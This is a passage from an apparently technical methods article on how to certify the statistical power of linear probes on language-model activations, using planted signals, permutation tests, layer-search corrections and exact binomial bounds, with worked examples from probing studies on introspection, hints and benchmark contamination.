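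A random direction v mixes high-variance and low-variance axes. The high-variance axes dominate s, but a linear probe can exploit the low-variance ones, where the same shift is easier to detect. Hai and Li express the best linear AUROC in terms of the Mahalanobis separation, the distance between the class means after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. This separation equals ε only if v is a principal axis of the noise, and is larger otherwise. In the earlier example with 4,096 axes, 100 of which have variance 20 and the rest about 0.52, planting ε = 1 along a typical random direction gives a Mahalanobis separation of 1.36. This raises the best linear AUROC from 0.76 to 0.83, so a certificate for "δ = 1" would be based on a signal that is easier to detect than readers expect.

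The planted effect also depends on whether researchers choose v before or after standardising the activations. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A direction that weights them equally after standardisation shifts the first coordinate 100 times as much as the second in the original activations. Researchers should therefore record in the certificate which space they chose v in.

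### Which examples and tokens carry the signal

The recipe shifts every positive example by the same amount, which is about the easiest pattern for a linear probe to find. A model might represent deception more strongly in some answers than in others, or use different directions for different kinds of deception. The table shows how much these differences can matter when the average shift has a size of one standard deviation. It assumes normal scores and uncorrelated directions with equal variance.

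| Signal in the positive class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same shift in every example | 0.76 |
| Shifts that vary between examples, with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.72 |
| A shift along one of four directions, chosen at random for each example | 0.64 |
| A shift of 10 in a tenth of the examples | 0.55 |
| A shift of 1 in a random sense, forwards or backwards along v | 0.50 |

The last signal is as large as the first in every example, but no linear probe can find it because the class means are equal. Shifting examples along several directions can also help the probe. If every positive example is shifted by 1 along each of the four directions, the separation is 2 and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

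When only a fraction p of the positive class carries the signal, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + p/2, however strong the signal is. In Hai and Li's design, the negative class has its own markers, which raises the limit to 0.5 + p(2 − p)/2. With p = 0.3, the limits are 0.65 and 0.755. Researchers should therefore report which classes carry the signal and how often.

The choice of tokens can change the result even more. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens whose projections onto v have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, and the probe reads the average activation over the prompt. A shift of one standard deviation at every token gives a separation of 2.15, because averaging removes much of the noise. The same shift at a single token gives 0.04. A probe that reads only the last token would have a separation of 1 if that token is shifted and 0 otherwise. A certificate for a signal at every token therefore doesn't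 cover one that appears briefly in the middle of an answer.

### An injection test on training checkpoints

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, planted a signal to interpret a null result about how small transformers learn to add numbers modulo 97. At selected checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), Truong tripled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights, for 200 steps and measured how the test loss responded. Truong wanted to match each checkpoint with one from an independent run that would respond in the same way.

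Truong first matched checkpoints by three conventional measurements (weight norm, training loss and test loss), then added fifteen more measurements of their weights, activations and gradients. Adding these reduced the average difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1%. As a control, Truong took the part of the fifteen measurements that the first three couldn't predict and shuffled it between runs. The reduction was at least as large in 30% of these shuffled versions, so the result was null.

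To check whether a real signal would have passed the control, Truong standardised the part of the response that the conventional measurements couldn't predict and added it, at varying strengths, to the unpredicted part of each of the fifteen measurements. A strength of 1 meant one standard deviation of that part. At each strength, Truong reran the whole pipeline, including the fitting, the shuffled control and the comparison.

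| Strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the response gap | 16.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 27.2% | 34.6% | 32.5% |

Detection began at strength 1. The exceedance, the share of shuffled versions that did at least as well as the real result, was 0.197 at strength 0.5. It fell to 0.016 at strength 1 and stayed there. Truong counts the real result as one of the versions, and the two figures equal 12/61 and 1/61. This suggests that each strength had 60 shuffles and that 0.016 was the lowest possible value.

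Injecting a signal also widens the spread of the measurements, so Truong converted the signal strengths to a scale that accounts for this. On that scale, the detection threshold was 0.710 and the aligned signal in the real measurements was 0.092. Truong concludes that the test's insensitivity doesn't readily explain the null result for signals at or above the threshold, and makes no claim about weaker ones. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover the signal the measurements appear to carry, which is about an eighth of the threshold and too weak for the test to detect reliably.

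The reduction doesn't always grow with injection strength. It was smaller at strength 0.25 than with no injection, and smaller at 4 than at 2. Truong reports one value for each strength, so the dips could be noise or a real feature of the pipeline. For the same reason, the test locates a threshold for one dataset but doesn't estimate power, which would require many reruns with fresh randomness.

Truong restricts the conclusion to the kind of signal injected, which is linearly aligned with the response. The conclusion doesn't cover non-linear signals or signals spread over directions that the projection doesn't capture. The injected signal also appeared in all fifteen measurements at once, and a signal in only one or two of them would probably be harder to find.

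### Signals that have to pass through the model

A signal added where the probe reads has no chance to fade. If researchers add a vector at an early layer and read a later one, the signal has to survive the model's own computation, and the test covers any loss along the way.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* planted an effect in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers. Each prompt listed nine short numbered sentences. At layer 0, the researchers added the same vector to every word token of one sentence, and at layer 24 they trained a probe to identify that sentence from the last token of the prompt. They hadn't altered the last token, so the signal could reach it only through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. In a related experiment, they blocked later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, and the signal disappeared from those tokens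 completely.

The planted effect was a vector added to the activations at one layer. Its strength was its length as a multiple of the median activation length at that layer. Half the prompts used random directions, and the other half used concept vectors, each calculated as the average activation for a word such as "volcanoes" minus the average for 99 other words. At strength 4, the probe identified the altered sentence in 99.1% of held-out trials, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

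This result depends heavily on the injection layer and the amount of training. When the researchers injected at layer 6 with the same relative strength, accuracy fell to 83.1% (86.1% for concept vectors and 80.2% for random directions). With layer-0 injections at strength 1, accuracy rose from 18.3% in the untrained network to 76.9% after 8.4 billion training tokens.

A second experiment removed the instructions and the question. The researchers injected random directions at layer 6 and read layer 24 either immediately after the sentences or 256 tokens later. In the fully pretrained model, the probe's accuracy was:

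| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the list | 14.3% | 24.3% | 50.7% | 53.0% | 48.1% |
| 256 tokens later | 14.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 14.8% | 14.3% |

The probe could locate a signal in about half the trials, but it could not detect that signal 256 tokens later. The researchers would have missed this loss if they had added a vector directly at the later token.

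The runs at strength 0, where nothing is injected, are just as important. Their accuracy should have been about 11.1%, the chance level, but it was about 14%. Permutation checks gave p-values of 0.014 and 0.018 for the excess, which the researchers couldn't explain. They therefore compared the injected runs with 14% as well as with chance. Without the runs at strength 0, an accuracy of 14.8% might have looked like a faint surviving signal.

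The model's computation can also make a signal easier for a probe to read. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, probes at the site of an intervention distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Probes at every deeper layer tested made no errors on held-out data.

The size of an early injection is hard to interpret. A vector four times as long as a typical activation disturbs the model crudely, so detecting it is little evidence of power to detect subtle signals. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that a random direction usually disturbs the model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so it calibrates some of its random controls by their effect on the model's output. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) starts instead from a direction with a known function. It averages activations from examples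 of a task and injects the resulting direction into a prompt that doesn't specify the task, to check that its method can recover a state the model can use.

### Cues in the text and traits in the weights

Researchers can also plant an effect by changing the input instead of the activations. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) inserts hints into questions and compares the model's output probabilities with and without each hint. The comparison shows whether the hint influenced the answer, and this result is the label for a linear probe at the answer letter. This method tests every step from text to probe, including the choice of token. Predicting whether a hint influenced the answer is also harder than predicting whether a hint is present, which a probe could learn from the words alone.

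However, researchers can't set the separation in advance, and the cue may introduce other differences. Hai and Li limited those differences by writing their marked and neutral sentences for the same 340 contexts, and they gave the neutral sentences random labels.

Training a trait into the weights comes closest to a natural effect, because the model has to form its own representation of the trait. For contamination, Braun proposes randomly splitting a pool of test items before training, then adding one half to the training data and withholding the other. Apart from chance differences, the halves then differ only in whether the model has seen them. Repeating the included items between 1 and 32 times creates effects of graded strength.

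Training can also fail to produce the intended representation, so a probe's null result may be due to the training rather than the probe. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* guards against this in a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction modulo 10. Over three random seeds, it checks whether the target internal state has formed before testing whether its method can recover that state.

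A trained-in control should also include cases the model didn't see in training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report injected vectors, using 400 runs with an injection and 400 without. The model then answered correctly on all 100 new directions and all 100 unaltered runs, so it hadn't just memorised the training vectors. This validated the study's test of verbal reports, but a linear probe would need its own control. Estimating power this way requires another training run for every replicate with fresh training randomness, whereas adding a vector to stored activations takes almost no computation.

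## Measuring how often the probe finds the planted effect

The share of reruns that detect a planted effect estimates the real study's power well only if each rerun repeats every step the real data will go through and the test rarely rejects the null hypothesis when the data contain no effect.

### The replicate algorithm

Researchers choose a list of effect sizes, including zero, and a number of replicates for each size, for example 200. One replicate consists of these steps:

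1. Plant the effect: draw new random labels, choose a new direction and add the signal to the positive class.
2. Split the examples into a training set and a held-out set, keeping each item family on one side.
3. Fit the preprocessing, such as standardisation or dimension reduction, on the training set alone.
4. Choose the penalty, the layer and any other settings, again using only the training set.
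5. Fit the probe.
6. Calculate the test statistic, such as the AUROC, on the held-out set.
7. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 3 to 6 many times to build the permutation null.
8. Record whether the test rejects.

The shuffles in step 7 give a p-value:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

B is the number of shuffles, and k is how many of them score at least as high as the unshuffled data. With 99 shuffles, a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if k is 4 or less.

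### Power in the running example

The running example has activations with 4,096 dimensions, a mean-difference probe and 100 held-out examples per class. With 4,000 training examples, the fitting formula and the normal approximation predict these results:

| Planted separation δ | Best linear AUROC | Mean AUROC of the fitted probe | Power | Expected detections in 200 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
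| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 183 |
| 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.68 | Over 0.99 | 199 |

Power reaches 0.80 at a separation of about δ = 0.9, which is the minimum detectable effect, and falls quickly for smaller effects. The pipeline detects the planted effect in nine out of ten studies at δ = 1, but in only one out of five at δ = 0.5.

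These are planning figures, and counts from actual replicates also carry sampling error. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) does not treat an estimate of 80.24%, even from 10,000 simulated runs, as proof that the true power exceeds 80%.

### Building the permutation null

The shuffles have to match the study's design. If all paraphrases of a question share a label, researchers should shuffle labels between questions, not between individual prompts. If they assigned labels within matched groups, they should shuffle within those groups. Shuffling clustered labels one by one usually makes the null distribution too narrow, so the test rejects the null hypothesis too often.

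Researchers can avoid refitting the probe for every shuffle if they have a single held-out set that played no part in fitting or in choosing settings. They can then keep the fitted probe and shuffle only the held-out labels. Hai and Li point out that this shortcut doesn't work under cross-validation. Each example's score then comes from a probe trained on the labels of other examples in the same test, so scores and labels are no longer independent. Shuffling all the labels and refitting reproduces that dependence.

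A fixed percentile of the shuffled scores is a better threshold for rejecting the null than the highest shuffled score. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* explains that the highest score keeps rising as researchers add shuffles, so a better estimate of the null makes the test harder to pass. With 19 shuffles, a probe with no signal beats them all 5% of the time, and with 200 shuffles only 0.5% of the time. In the running example with δ = 1, requiring the real score to beat all 200 shuffled scores would lower power from 0.91 to about 0.6. With a fixed percentile, using 99 shuffles instead of an unlimited number lowers power by only about one percentage point.

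### Leaving steps out of the rerun

Each step in the pipeline can lose some of the signal or add variation. A rerun that skips a step omits that step's effects, so its power estimate is usually too high.

Skipping the fitting step can distort the power estimate the most. Since researchers know the direction they planted, they could score the held-out examples along it directly. In the running example with δ = 1, this gives power above 0.99 whatever the training set size, compared with 0.28 for a probe that must learn the direction from 400 examples.

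Researchers can also easily forget to apply the final decision rule when measuring how often the probe finds the planted effect. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, a permutation test with a linear probe detected a planted signal of 0.005 nats in 191 of 200 replicates in one setting and in all 200 in another. The study's stricter criterion also requires the real feature to beat a block of random noise of the same width, which reduced the detections to 133 and 162. For real data, the study further requires success in at least two training runs of the model. The power of this complete rule cannot be inferred from the power of the single test, and the study reports that it is unknown.

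Re-splitting the same examples with a new random seed doesn't produce an independent replicate. Hai and Li averaged their AUROC over five such seeds, and an earlier version of their test treated the five results as independent, dividing the standard deviation by √5. With no signal in the data, that test rejected the null 22% to 37% of the time at a nominal 5% level. If the five results were identical, averaging them would not reduce the noise, but dividing by √5 would lower the rejection threshold from 1.645 standard deviations to 0.74, which a normal variable exceeds 23% of the time.

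### Runs with no planted effect

When ε = 0, a test at the 5% level should reject in about 5% of the replicates. With 200 replicates, a correct test produces between 4 and 16 rejections about 97% of the time. A test with a true false positive rate of 8% averages 16 rejections, so it would often fall within that range. With 1,000 replicates, the range for a correct test narrows to roughly 37 to 63, and a test with an 8% rate nearly always lands above it. The 20 random splits that Braun recommends can therefore reveal only large errors in the false positive rate.

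Hai and Li ran 1,000 replicates in most of their settings. Their correction for cross-validation lowered the false positive rates of the seed-averaged AUROC from 6.7–11.0% to 1.7–4.1%. A rate well above 5% undermines a certificate, because some of the "detections" in the power estimate would have happened without the planted effect. A test that always rejects, for example, has a power of 1 at every effect size. A rate below 5% reduces power somewhat but does not undermine the certificate.

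*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* tests whether the internal routing values of image classifiers help predict the classifiers' mistakes when a probe already has the classifier's confidence. To create data with a known answer, the study generated new correct-or-incorrect labels from the confidence alone, so the routing values could add nothing. A small neural-network probe still showed a benefit from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations.

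The cause was a standard software setting. During training, the software saved the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy, but the study compared probes by log loss, which also depends on how good the predicted probabilities are. On average, the software saved the baseline probe after 18 passes through the data, when its probabilities were still poor. Most of the apparent benefit of routing came from this weakness in the baseline. When the study instead picked the version with the lowest log loss from the same training runs, false detections fell from 50 of 120 to none. A linear probe has no such choice of version, and its comparison reported no false benefits.

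The faulty test would have looked adequate to anyone who measured only its power. In one setting, it detected a planted signal in 16 of 20 replicates, which meets the customary power target of 0.80, but it also gave a positive result in 11 of 20 replicates with no signal. A second implementation reported a benefit in 78% and 77% of runs at two planted signal strengths, and in 69% of runs with no signal.

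Subtracting the second rate from the first doesn't fix such a result, because the difference is not the power of any valid test. Researchers have to correct the test or raise its threshold, confirm that the rejection rate at ε = 0 is acceptable, and then measure power again. The corrected test here is the loss comparison described earlier, which never detected the planted signal of 0.005 nats.

### Searching over layers

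Many studies fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. Suppose the model in the running example has 32 layers, none of them has a signal, and their scores are independent. The highest AUROC would average about 0.58, and at least one layer would exceed the single-test threshold of 0.567 in 81% of studies. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real percentage would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

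*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this inflation in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output when chosen on test data, but scored more than 0.01 below it when chosen on validation data. In 11 comparisons, the intermediate layer beat the output either way.

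The simplest correction is to choose the layer before looking at the held-out data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a mean-difference probe at each of 32 layers and takes the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training set, keeping paired examples together during this search. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* similarly picks the best of five probe types on a separate calibration split before it calculates power.

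A search on training data leaves the false positive rate unchanged, but it can pick the wrong layer. Suppose a signal with δ = 1 is at only one of the 32 layers in the running example. With 4,000 training examples, the cross-validated AUROC at that layer is about 0.61, while the best of the other layers typically reaches about 0.52. The search almost always picks the right layer, and power stays near 0.91. With 400 training examples, it picks the right layer only about 18% of the time, and power falls from 0.28 to about 0.09. These estimates assume the layers are independent.

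Alternatively, researchers can test every layer on the held-out data and use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 32 layers, this raises the AUROC threshold to 0.62 and lowers the chance of detecting the signal at its own layer from 0.91 to about 0.52. The correction controls false positives. When Hai and Li ran families of 24 uncorrected tests on data without a signal, they found at least one false positive 83% to 95% of the time. Their corrected test with a Bonferroni threshold reduced this to 3% or less.

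A max-statistic permutation test usually wastes less statistical power when the scores are correlated. Researchers repeat the search on each shuffle, record only the best score, and compare the best real score with these maxima. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) applied this test to a search of 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, for places where the distances between demographic groups resemble the differences in their survey answers. The score was a rank correlation between the two sets of distances, not a probe's AUROC, but the selection problem is the same. With shuffled groups, the 95th percentile of the best correlation among 1,024 attention heads was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. The best real correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and exceeded the relevant threshold in all six cases.

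Passing that test shows that some location carries a signal, but the best location's score still overstates the signal's strength. Robbani therefore also used some of the prompts or groups to choose locations and scored those locations on the rest. The correlation fell from 0.61 to between 0.41 and 0.52 for race combined with party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for race combined with religion.

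Some studies look for the first layer where information appears instead of the best layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) defines this onset as the first layer where the scores pass a threshold and stay above it. The paper mentions evidence that the first layer above a threshold is a biased estimate of the onset, but keeps its threshold rule because the rule was registered in advance.

The replicates have to use the same detection rule as the real analysis, and the planted effect has to take a form that the rule can detect. For example, a rule that requires several consecutive layers above a threshold will miss even a strong signal planted at a single layer.

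### A contamination test built from four corrections

Braun's *Excess Separability* shows that getting a probing test through these checks can take a lot of work. The probe looks for benchmark contamination by trying to separate the suspect items from reference items the model has not seen. However, if the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can separate them even when the model has not memorised the suspect items.

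Braun tries to distinguish the two by the pattern across layers. A difference in wording is already present at layer 0, before the model has done any computation, whereas a trace of memorisation should appear later. The test statistic is a weighted sum over the layers:

T = Σ wₗ (Aₗ − Pₗ)

Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l, averaged over the two classes. Pₗ is a placebo baseline, the accuracy of a similar probe that separates two groups of reference items. The model has seen neither group, so this accuracy reflects only differences in the text. The analyst forms the groups by picking a surface feature of the text and taking items from opposite ends of its range. The weights wₗ sum to zero, so T measures the shape of the profile across layers, not its overall height.

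Braun developed the protocol on two simulators, to avoid conclusions that hold for only one kind of artificial data. The first generates each layer independently, with equal variance in every direction. The second is closer to a real transformer, with noise that accumulates from layer to layer, frequent extreme values, and much more variance in a few directions than in the rest. The correlation between the first and last layers is 0.01 in the first simulator and 0.65 in the second. Both have 96 dimensions and 12 layers, with 200 suspect items, 400 reference items and 300 shuffles per test.

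### Making thousands of refits affordable

Refitted permutations soon become expensive. With 200 replicates, five effect sizes and 99 shuffles, researchers have to run the pipeline 100,000 times, and each run may include five folds at 32 layers. Braun avoids most of this cost by using ridge regression, with labels coded as +1 and −1. Its weights are:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the training activations, y the labels and λ the penalty on large weights, while I is the identity matrix. For held-out activations Z, the predicted scores are:

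Zw = Πy, where Π = Z(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix Π, called a smoother, does not depend on the labels, so researchers can calculate it once and multiply it by each shuffled set of labels. This gives exactly the same result as refitting the probe to those labels. For cross-validation, they assemble Π fold by fold, so that no example contributes to its own prediction.

With 1,000 items per set and 2,048 dimensions, building the smoother took 6.5 seconds, and running 2,000 shuffles then took 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe for each shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. Logistic regression has no equivalent shortcut, because its predictions are not a linear function of the labels.

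The shortcut is exact only if λ doesn't depend on the labels. Braun describes choosing λ on an inner split of the training data. If that choice uses the labels, λ has to be chosen again for each shuffle, and one smoother won't work for all shuffles. Researchers can either fix λ in advance or calculate one smoother for each candidate value and repeat the choice for every shuffle.

### What the simulations found

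Four parts of the final protocol replaced simpler versions that had failed in simulations without contamination. The nominal false positive rate was 0.05 throughout:

| Part of the test | Simpler version | False positive rate | Replacement | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Highest accuracy minus a text-only control | 0.030 to 0.988 | Contrast across layers | 0.000 to 0.025 |
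| Expected profile | Flat across layers | Up to 0.717 | Measured placebo baseline | 0.050 |
| Null distribution | Resampled items, fixed probe | 0.030 to 0.087 | Shuffled labels, refitted probe | 0.020 to 0.025 |
| Placebo sample | Half the size of the main comparison | 0.217 | Same size | 0.067 |

The first row is the most alarming because the simpler statistic's false positive rate rose from 0.030 to 0.988 as the control probe went from 96 features to 1,200, although the model had memorised nothing. This statistic subtracts the accuracy of the control probe, which uses only features of the text, from that of the main probe. With more features, the control probe has more weights to estimate from the same number of items, so it fits worse. Its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which widened the gap between the two probes. In the contrast across layers, the control accuracy is the same at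 every layer, so it cancels when multiplied by weights that add up to zero.

Assuming a flat profile can make the test give false positives or miss a planted effect. When text differences became easier to read in later layers, the test rejected the null far too often. In the second simulator, accumulating noise lowered the profile from 0.754 to 0.657 without any memorisation, and the uncorrected test lost all its power.

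The third row compares two ways of estimating chance variation. An item bootstrap resamples the scored items while keeping the fitted probe fixed, so it leaves out the variation from fitting, which shuffling the labels and refitting the probe includes. The gain from refitting is small compared with the other three gains, since the bootstrap's worst rate was 0.087.

With all four corrections, power at a planted strength of 1.5 was 0.860 in the first simulator and 0.780 in the second. It reached 1.000 in both at a strength of 3. Braun describes power as crossing 0.8 near a strength of 1.5 in both simulators, although 0.780 falls slightly short. Each setting had only 40 to 60 replicates, so the estimates at 1.5 could each be off by about 0.1.

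Power also depended on which surface feature the analyst chose for the placebo. When Braun replaced a feature closely related to the real difference between the items with a loosely related one, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450. The false positive rate stayed at or below 0.050, so the simulations suggested that a poor choice could make the test miss contamination but not cause false alarms.

### What the simulations missed

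Braun first applied the protocol to two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Four audits compared Pile training documents with held-out Pile documents. All four were null, with p-values between 0.94 and 1.00, which is unsurprising because the models were trained on each training document about once. Two more audits used WikiMIA, a test set that divides Wikipedia text by date. A classifier with no access to the model could tell the two halves of WikiMIA apart with about 0.86 accuracy, so the protocol gave no verdict.

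These audits supported the decision to measure the baseline rather than assume it was the same at every layer. Placebo accuracy varied across layers by up to 3.9 percentage points in the Pile audits and by up to 29.1 points in the WikiMIA audits.

A harder test used models that Yonatan Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random subset of items from PIQA, a question-answering benchmark, to the training data of models with 1.4 billion parameters. Random selection made the included and withheld items comparable. Braun ran four audits, varying the number of copies in the training data and the amount of text that the probe could read:

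| Copies in training | Text read | p, baseline treated as exact | Baseline spread relative to the null | p, baseline spread included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The third audit's apparent detection was significant only with the baseline correction, and two other details also counted against it. Items that appeared 7 times gave a stronger result than items that appeared 50 times. With 7 copies, the statistic was positive for full records but negative for questions alone.

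The problem was that the permutation test treated the baseline as exact, even though the analyst estimates it from a random split of the reference items. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds for each audit, the baseline always varied more than the null distribution used to judge the result.

If the two sources of variation are independent and roughly normal, their variances add. For the third audit, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65 times what the test assumed. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47, or a p-value of about 0.07, close to the 0.0745 that Braun obtained by adding the variation to the null distribution. The protocol therefore issued no verdict. Eight seeds give only a rough estimate of the baseline's spread, so the new p-value is also approximate.

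By the same arithmetic, with the baseline ratios in these audits, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would actually reject 16% to 19% of the time when there is no effect. If researchers then raised the threshold to restore the 5% rate, a power certified as 0.80 would be only 0.38 to 0.45.

This did not show up in the simulations because their surface feature came directly from the variable that made the items differ, which kept the baseline stable. When Braun simulated a poorer feature, the standard deviation of the baseline rose about twentyfold. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, based on few replicates, that a poor feature does not cause false alarms.

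Simulated power can be too high even when the simulation is careful and the test passes its checks at ε = 0, because a simulator includes only the variation its designer thought of. Replicates on real activations are more informative if they re-estimate every quantity that the real analysis estimates. For this protocol, each replicate would need a new placebo split, both with a planted effect and without one.

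## Setting the confidence-interval threshold for certification

The replicates produce a count of detections, such as 183 in 200. To certify power from that count, researchers calculate a lower confidence bound on the detection rate and check that it exceeds a target they set in advance, such as 0.80.

### A detection rate or a single detection

A similar-sounding but much weaker rule is to plant an effect, run the pipeline once and check that the confidence interval on the probe's score excludes chance. In the running example with 4,000 training examples, one run at δ = 1 might give an AUROC of 0.62 with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.70. This interval excludes 0.5, so the run detected the planted effect, but it doesn't show how often other runs would. Even with 400 training examples and a power of only 0.28, a researcher could report success after one lucky run. One detection in one run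 gives a lower bound of just 0.05 on power, which is no higher than the test's false positive rate.

Adding held-out examples narrows the confidence interval on a score and increases the power itself, whereas adding replicates narrows the interval on the power estimate without changing the power.

A single run with a very strong planted effect is still a quick way to detect a broken pipeline, because a failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

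### The exact binomial interval

If the replicates are independent and each detects the effect with probability p, the number of detections X follows a binomial distribution. The exact interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses that distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. For k detections in n replicates, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that solves:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

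The sum runs from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i replicates from n. If the true power were lower than this p, a count of k or more would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore too high in at most 5% of studies.

With no misses, the equation reduces to pⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is 0.05^(1/n). Thirteen detections in 13 replicates give 0.794, and 14 in 14 give 0.807, so certifying a power of 0.80 takes at least 14 replicates. Certifying 0.90 takes at least 29 replicates without a miss, and 0.95 takes at least 59.

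With 200 replicates, 170 detections are enough to certify a power of 0.80 at a one-sided error rate of 5%. If the true power were exactly 0.80, 170 or more detections would occur 4.3% of the time, and 169 or more would occur 6.3% of the time. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval allows an error of only 2.5% on that side, so it requires 172 detections. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which bound they will use.

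The running example's 183 detections, an estimated power of 0.915, pass either way, with a two-sided lower bound of 0.87. A power estimate of 0.86 from 50 replicates, about the number Braun used per setting, fails because its two-sided lower bound is 0.73. The lower bounds differ by about 0.14, although the estimates differ by only 0.055.

Wilson's formula gives nearly the same bounds as the exact method with 200 replicates, but it is too lenient with only a few. Its one-sided lower bound exceeds 0.80 after 11 detections in 11 replicates. A pipeline with a power of exactly 0.80 would do this 8.6% of the time, which is more than the nominal 5% error rate.

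### How many replicates to run

A pipeline can pass certification with fourteen replicates, but even a good one usually fails. The table shows how many detections the one-sided exact bound requires for a target of 0.80, and the chance that a pipeline reaches that number.

| Replicates | Detections needed | Chance of passing if power is 0.85 | Chance of passing if power is 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
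| 14 | 14 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 87 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 170 | 0.55 | Over 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 822 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

Two hundred replicates are plenty for the running example, whose power at δ = 1 is 0.91. A pipeline with a power of 0.85 would fail certification nearly half the time with 200 replicates, so its designers should either run about 1,000 or collect more data.

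Researchers can't simply add replicates until the bound clears the target. If they check after 14, 50, 100 and 200 replicates, a pipeline whose power is exactly 0.80 gets four chances to pass, each with a probability of 4% to 5%. The total chance of a false certificate could be as high as 18%.

### Several effect sizes

Researchers usually want to know the smallest effect they can certify. They can find it without a stricter threshold by testing the planted effects from largest to smallest, each at the 95% level, and stopping at the first failure.

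In the running example, the expected counts are 199 detections in 200 for δ = 1.25, 183 for δ = 1, and 111 for δ = 0.75. The first two pass and the third fails, so the researchers certify δ = 1 and don't test δ = 0.5.

Stopping at the first effect size that fails keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%. A certificate is false if the true power at that effect size is 0.80 or less. The first such size on the list passes at most 5% of the time, and if it fails, testing stops before any later size can pass. This holds for a list of any length, provided the researchers fix the order in advance.

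A finer list of planted effect sizes can therefore give a sharper result with no statistical penalty. In the running example, a planted effect of δ = 0.95 has a power of about 0.86 and would pass about three-quarters of the time. A planted effect at the pipeline's minimum detectable size, about 0.9, would almost never pass because its true power is only 0.80.

The procedure works best when power rises with effect size. In Truong's pipeline, the strongest injection produced a smaller response than the next strongest. If a pipeline behaves this way, the largest effect might fail and end the certification immediately. Researchers should then investigate the failure instead of reordering the list.

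### Several layers

If researchers plant effects at 32 layers and certify each layer that passes, they have 32 chances to certify a layer falsely. Suppose the true power is exactly 0.80 at every layer and they run 14 replicates per layer. If the layers are independent, the researchers would falsely certify at least one layer 76% of the time.

With the Bonferroni correction and no misses, the requirement becomes 0.8ⁿ ≤ 0.05/32, which takes 29 replicates per layer, or 928 in total. With 200 replicates per layer, each layer needs 177 detections instead of 170.

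Researchers need no correction if they issue a single certificate for all 32 layers and issue it only when every layer passes. That certificate is wrong only if at least one layer has too little power, and such a layer passes at most 5% of the time. They also need no correction if the pipeline itself searches the layers and every replicate repeats the search, because there is then only one detection rate to certify.

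Pooling the replicates from all layers is unsafe because the resulting certificate can hide layers where the probe never detects the planted effect. For example, if power is 1 at 28 layers and 0 at the other four, the pooled detection rate is still 0.875.

### A gate without an interval

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* uses a target of 0.80 but doesn't require a confidence bound to exceed it. To measure the power of its test for extra information in an image classifier's routing values, the study generated data in which they carried a known amount:

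1. Fit a model that estimates the probability η of a correct answer from the classifier's real outputs.
2. Draw a new label T, equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake, using that probability.
3. Replace the routing values with random normal noise, and add λ(T − η) to one of them.

The outputs can't predict T − η, so λ controls how much new information the routing values contain. The study used 500,000 simulated samples to convert each λ into nats. Reaching about 0.010 nats required λ = 0.38 in one setting and 0.57 in the other. The classifier in the second setting was right about 90% of the time, compared with 69% in the first, which left less variation in the labels for the routing values to explain.

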